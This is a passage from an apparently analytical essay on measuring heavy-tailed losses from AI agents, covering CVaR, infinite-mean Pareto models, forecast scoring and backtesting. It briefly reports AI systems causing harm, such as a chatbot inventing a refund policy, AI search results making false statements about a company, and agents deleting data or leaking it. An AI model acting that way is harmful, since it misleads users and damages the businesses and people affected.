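That is reasonable for a bank, which knows roughly what it is worth. Larger uncertainty about the maximum matters much more. In their earlier example with an index of 0.8, raising the cut-off from 100 million to 10 billion would increase the true mean from 5,940 to about 15,500. Yet 98% of samples of 1,000 would contain no value above 100 million, so we could hardly ever tell from the data which cut-off was right.

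Chen and Wang agree that money is finite, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better. They also warn that imposing a bound can give varying or misleading results. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be sure that a real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model. Both sides accept that the observed losses do not determine the mean, but they disagree about whether to make up for this with an assumption.

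Moscadelli replaced CVaR with the median shortfall, which is the median loss in the tail instead of the average and is always finite. *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) uses it for two sets of losses with fitted shapes of 0.82 and 1.02, because CVaR exists for the first but not the second. However, the median of the worst 1% of losses is the VaR at 99.5%, so it ignores the size of losses beyond that point, and for agent B it is zero.

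For agents, the best bound is an enforced one, such as a cap on spending per episode. The CVaR of direct spending losses can't exceed that cap. The operator's net worth is a weaker choice because it limits what the operator can lose but not the harm to others. Cirillo and Taleb likewise leave out losses that spread beyond the bank. Losses from a leaked database have no comparable limit, so an analyst who needs their CVaR should report it under several assumed maxima.

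### What is known about agents' losses

Trout and colleagues argue that the tail is getting thicker, even though incidents per use appear to be falling. Their example for 2022 is a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, which led to an $812 award. For 2025, they cite Wolf River Electric's lawsuit against Google over false statements in AI search results that allegedly cost the Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. For 2026, they cite wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions. They add that models' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, and that Anthropic's Mythos-class models can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

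The largest loss would tend to grow even if the distribution of losses stayed the same, because more incidents mean more chances of an extreme one. Trout and colleagues' incident index rose 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025. With an unchanged Pareto tail, that increase would typically make the largest loss 3.8 times as large at a tail index of 1, or about eight times as large at 0.65. The jump from $812 to tens of millions is far larger, but the Air Canada case was widely reported and not necessarily the costliest failure of its year. A court award is also not comparable with a plaintiff's claim, and neither case involved an agent acting with tools.

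Larger losses do not necessarily mean a heavier tail. If every loss became ten times as large, the tail index would stay the same. The index falls, meaning the tail gets heavier, only if extreme losses become more common relative to moderate ones, and a few large cases aren't enough to show this. The argument about shared models is stronger, since a common failure can turn many small losses into one large one. Trout and colleagues conclude only that losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody makes much effort to control the worst risks. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in insurance for AI.

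The measured losses most similar to those from AI agents have very heavy tails. Chen and Wang cite tail indices of 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses at banks and 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. They also cite a study in which cost overruns on IT projects had an index of 1 or below. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) used the Hill estimator on cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 and found that most had an infinite mean, regardless of business sector. At an index of 0.65, the 99.9% VaR of a loss is about 35 times the 99% VaR.

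Agents' failures include mistaken payments, deleted data and leaks, which resemble these losses, so a heavy tail is a sensible starting assumption. But a particular agent's tail index could be quite different. An agent that can only issue refunds of up to $100 has no heavy tail in its direct losses, while one that administers a company's servers may have a tail as heavy as that of cyber losses.

No public record of agents' losses has enough data to fit a tail distribution. The Agent Incident Registry has too few dollar amounts to analyse, and Xu and colleagues state that no histories of settled insurance claims for agents exist yet. They collected 28 dollar amounts, so the top 5% is a single loss. Operators and insurers may have better private data, and Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers put theirs in a shared database.

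A larger public record could still give the wrong tail index if journalists report bigger losses more often. Suppose a loss ten times as large is three times as likely to reach the record. A true index of 1.2 would then appear to be about 0.7, so a finite mean would look infinite. Complete internal logs avoid this bias, though few operators have enough losses to fit a tail.

### Checking a forecast of CVaR

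An operator or insurer who estimates a risk should later compare the estimate with actual losses. Statisticians do this with a scoring function, which assigns each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and they rank forecasters by average penalty. The scoring function has to match the statistic being forecast, because squared error is lowest on average for a forecast of the true mean, while absolute error is lowest for the median. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a forecaster who knew the true mean of a volatile price and a pessimist who always forecast nearly zero, and the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error.

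Gneiting proves that no scoring function always gives the true CVaR the lowest average penalty, although such a function exists for VaR. Two agents show why. Agent A loses $500 in 2% of episodes, and agent B loses $50,000 in 0.01% of episodes. Both have a 99% CVaR of $500, so if such a function existed for CVaR, $500 would be the best forecast for each agent. If an operator sent each task to one of the two at random with equal probability, the average penalty for any forecast would be halfway between its average penalties for the two agents, so $500 would also be the best forecast for the combined system. But the combined system's 99% CVaR is $747.50, because its worst 1% of episodes includes both the rare $50,000 losses and many of the $500 losses, so no such function can exist for CVaR.

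Critics used this result as an argument for VaR. Fissler and Ziegel then proved that VaR and CVaR can be scored as a pair, and Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, explain how to use the result. If v is the forecast of VaR, e the forecast of CVaR, x the actual loss and β the tail level, one suitable score for positive values of e is

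[v + max(x − v, 0)/(1 − β)]/e + ln e.

The part in square brackets comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, so its average is lowest when v is the true VaR and then equals the true CVaR. The best e then minimises CVaR/e + ln e, so it equals the true CVaR.

*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) agrees that joint scoring answers the objection to CVaR, but says it is less clear how to apply the theory when each observation comes from a different distribution. This is usually the case for an agent whose model, tools and tasks keep changing.

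Scoring forecasts also doesn't make up for having too few failures. Agent B has a 99% VaR of $0 and a 99% CVaR of $1,000. Suppose a forecaster puts the CVaR at $100. In an episode without a loss, the penalty is ln e, where e is the forecast CVaR, so the lower forecast gets the lower penalty. Over 1,000 episodes, the correct forecast scores better only if there is at least one loss, which has a 9.5% chance. It takes about 30,000 episodes for the correct forecast to have a 95% chance of scoring better, the same number of episodes without a failure that it takes to rule out B's failure rate.

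Backtesting compares risk forecasts with later losses. It requires a forecast recorded before each period, the actual losses, and enough losses beyond the VaR to judge their average size. A 99% VaR should be exceeded in about ten episodes out of 1,000 if losses vary continuously. The average of those ten losses is as unreliable for checking a CVaR as it was for estimating one. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2020) also reports that the standard CVaR estimators can perform badly in backtests because they are biased.

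*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tests VaR at several levels at once instead of averaging the largest losses, since the average of several VaRs in the tail approximates CVaR. This method works for losses that vary smoothly, but it would miss agent B's losses because agent B's VaR is zero at every level up to 99.99%.

A traditional backtest checks whether the losses contradict the forecasts. Passing is weak evidence when the record is short, because even poor forecasts are then hard to reject. Fissler and colleagues prefer a comparative backtest, which scores the forecaster's model against an agreed standard model. In their simulations of 250 observations, traditional tests often accepted a crude model when a better-informed standard was available. The comparative test can also be set up so that the forecaster passes only by beating the standard, much as a new drug has to outperform an existing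 treatment. An insurer could apply the same rule to an operator that wants a lower premium based on its own risk model. The two sides would first have to agree on the scoring function, since many valid ones exist and they can rank imperfect forecasts differently.

### Why incident rates are easier to estimate

An incident rate avoids most of these difficulties because each episode counts as 0 or 1, so no single episode can dominate the average. If incidents are independent and fairly rare, the relative error of the rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of incidents. Agent A has about 200 incidents in 10,000 episodes, which gives a relative error of about 7%. Running four times as many episodes would halve that error, whatever the tail index. Rates are also easy to score, because the probability of an event is the mean of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0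 if it doesn't.

This precision comes from ignoring severity, so even an exact rate would not distinguish the three versions of agent A with different tail indices.

Counting losses above a fixed amount shows some of the difference between the two versions without fitting a tail. Over 1 million episodes, each version has about 20,000 incidents. The version with a tail index of 1.1 has about 53 losses above $10,000, while the version with an index of 3 has fewer than one on average. An operator can estimate the rate of losses above each of several amounts, with an ordinary confidence interval for each, and plot the results as part of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. The estimated curve ends at the largest observed loss, but the mean and CVaR of an agent with heavy-tailed losses depend largely on even larger losses.
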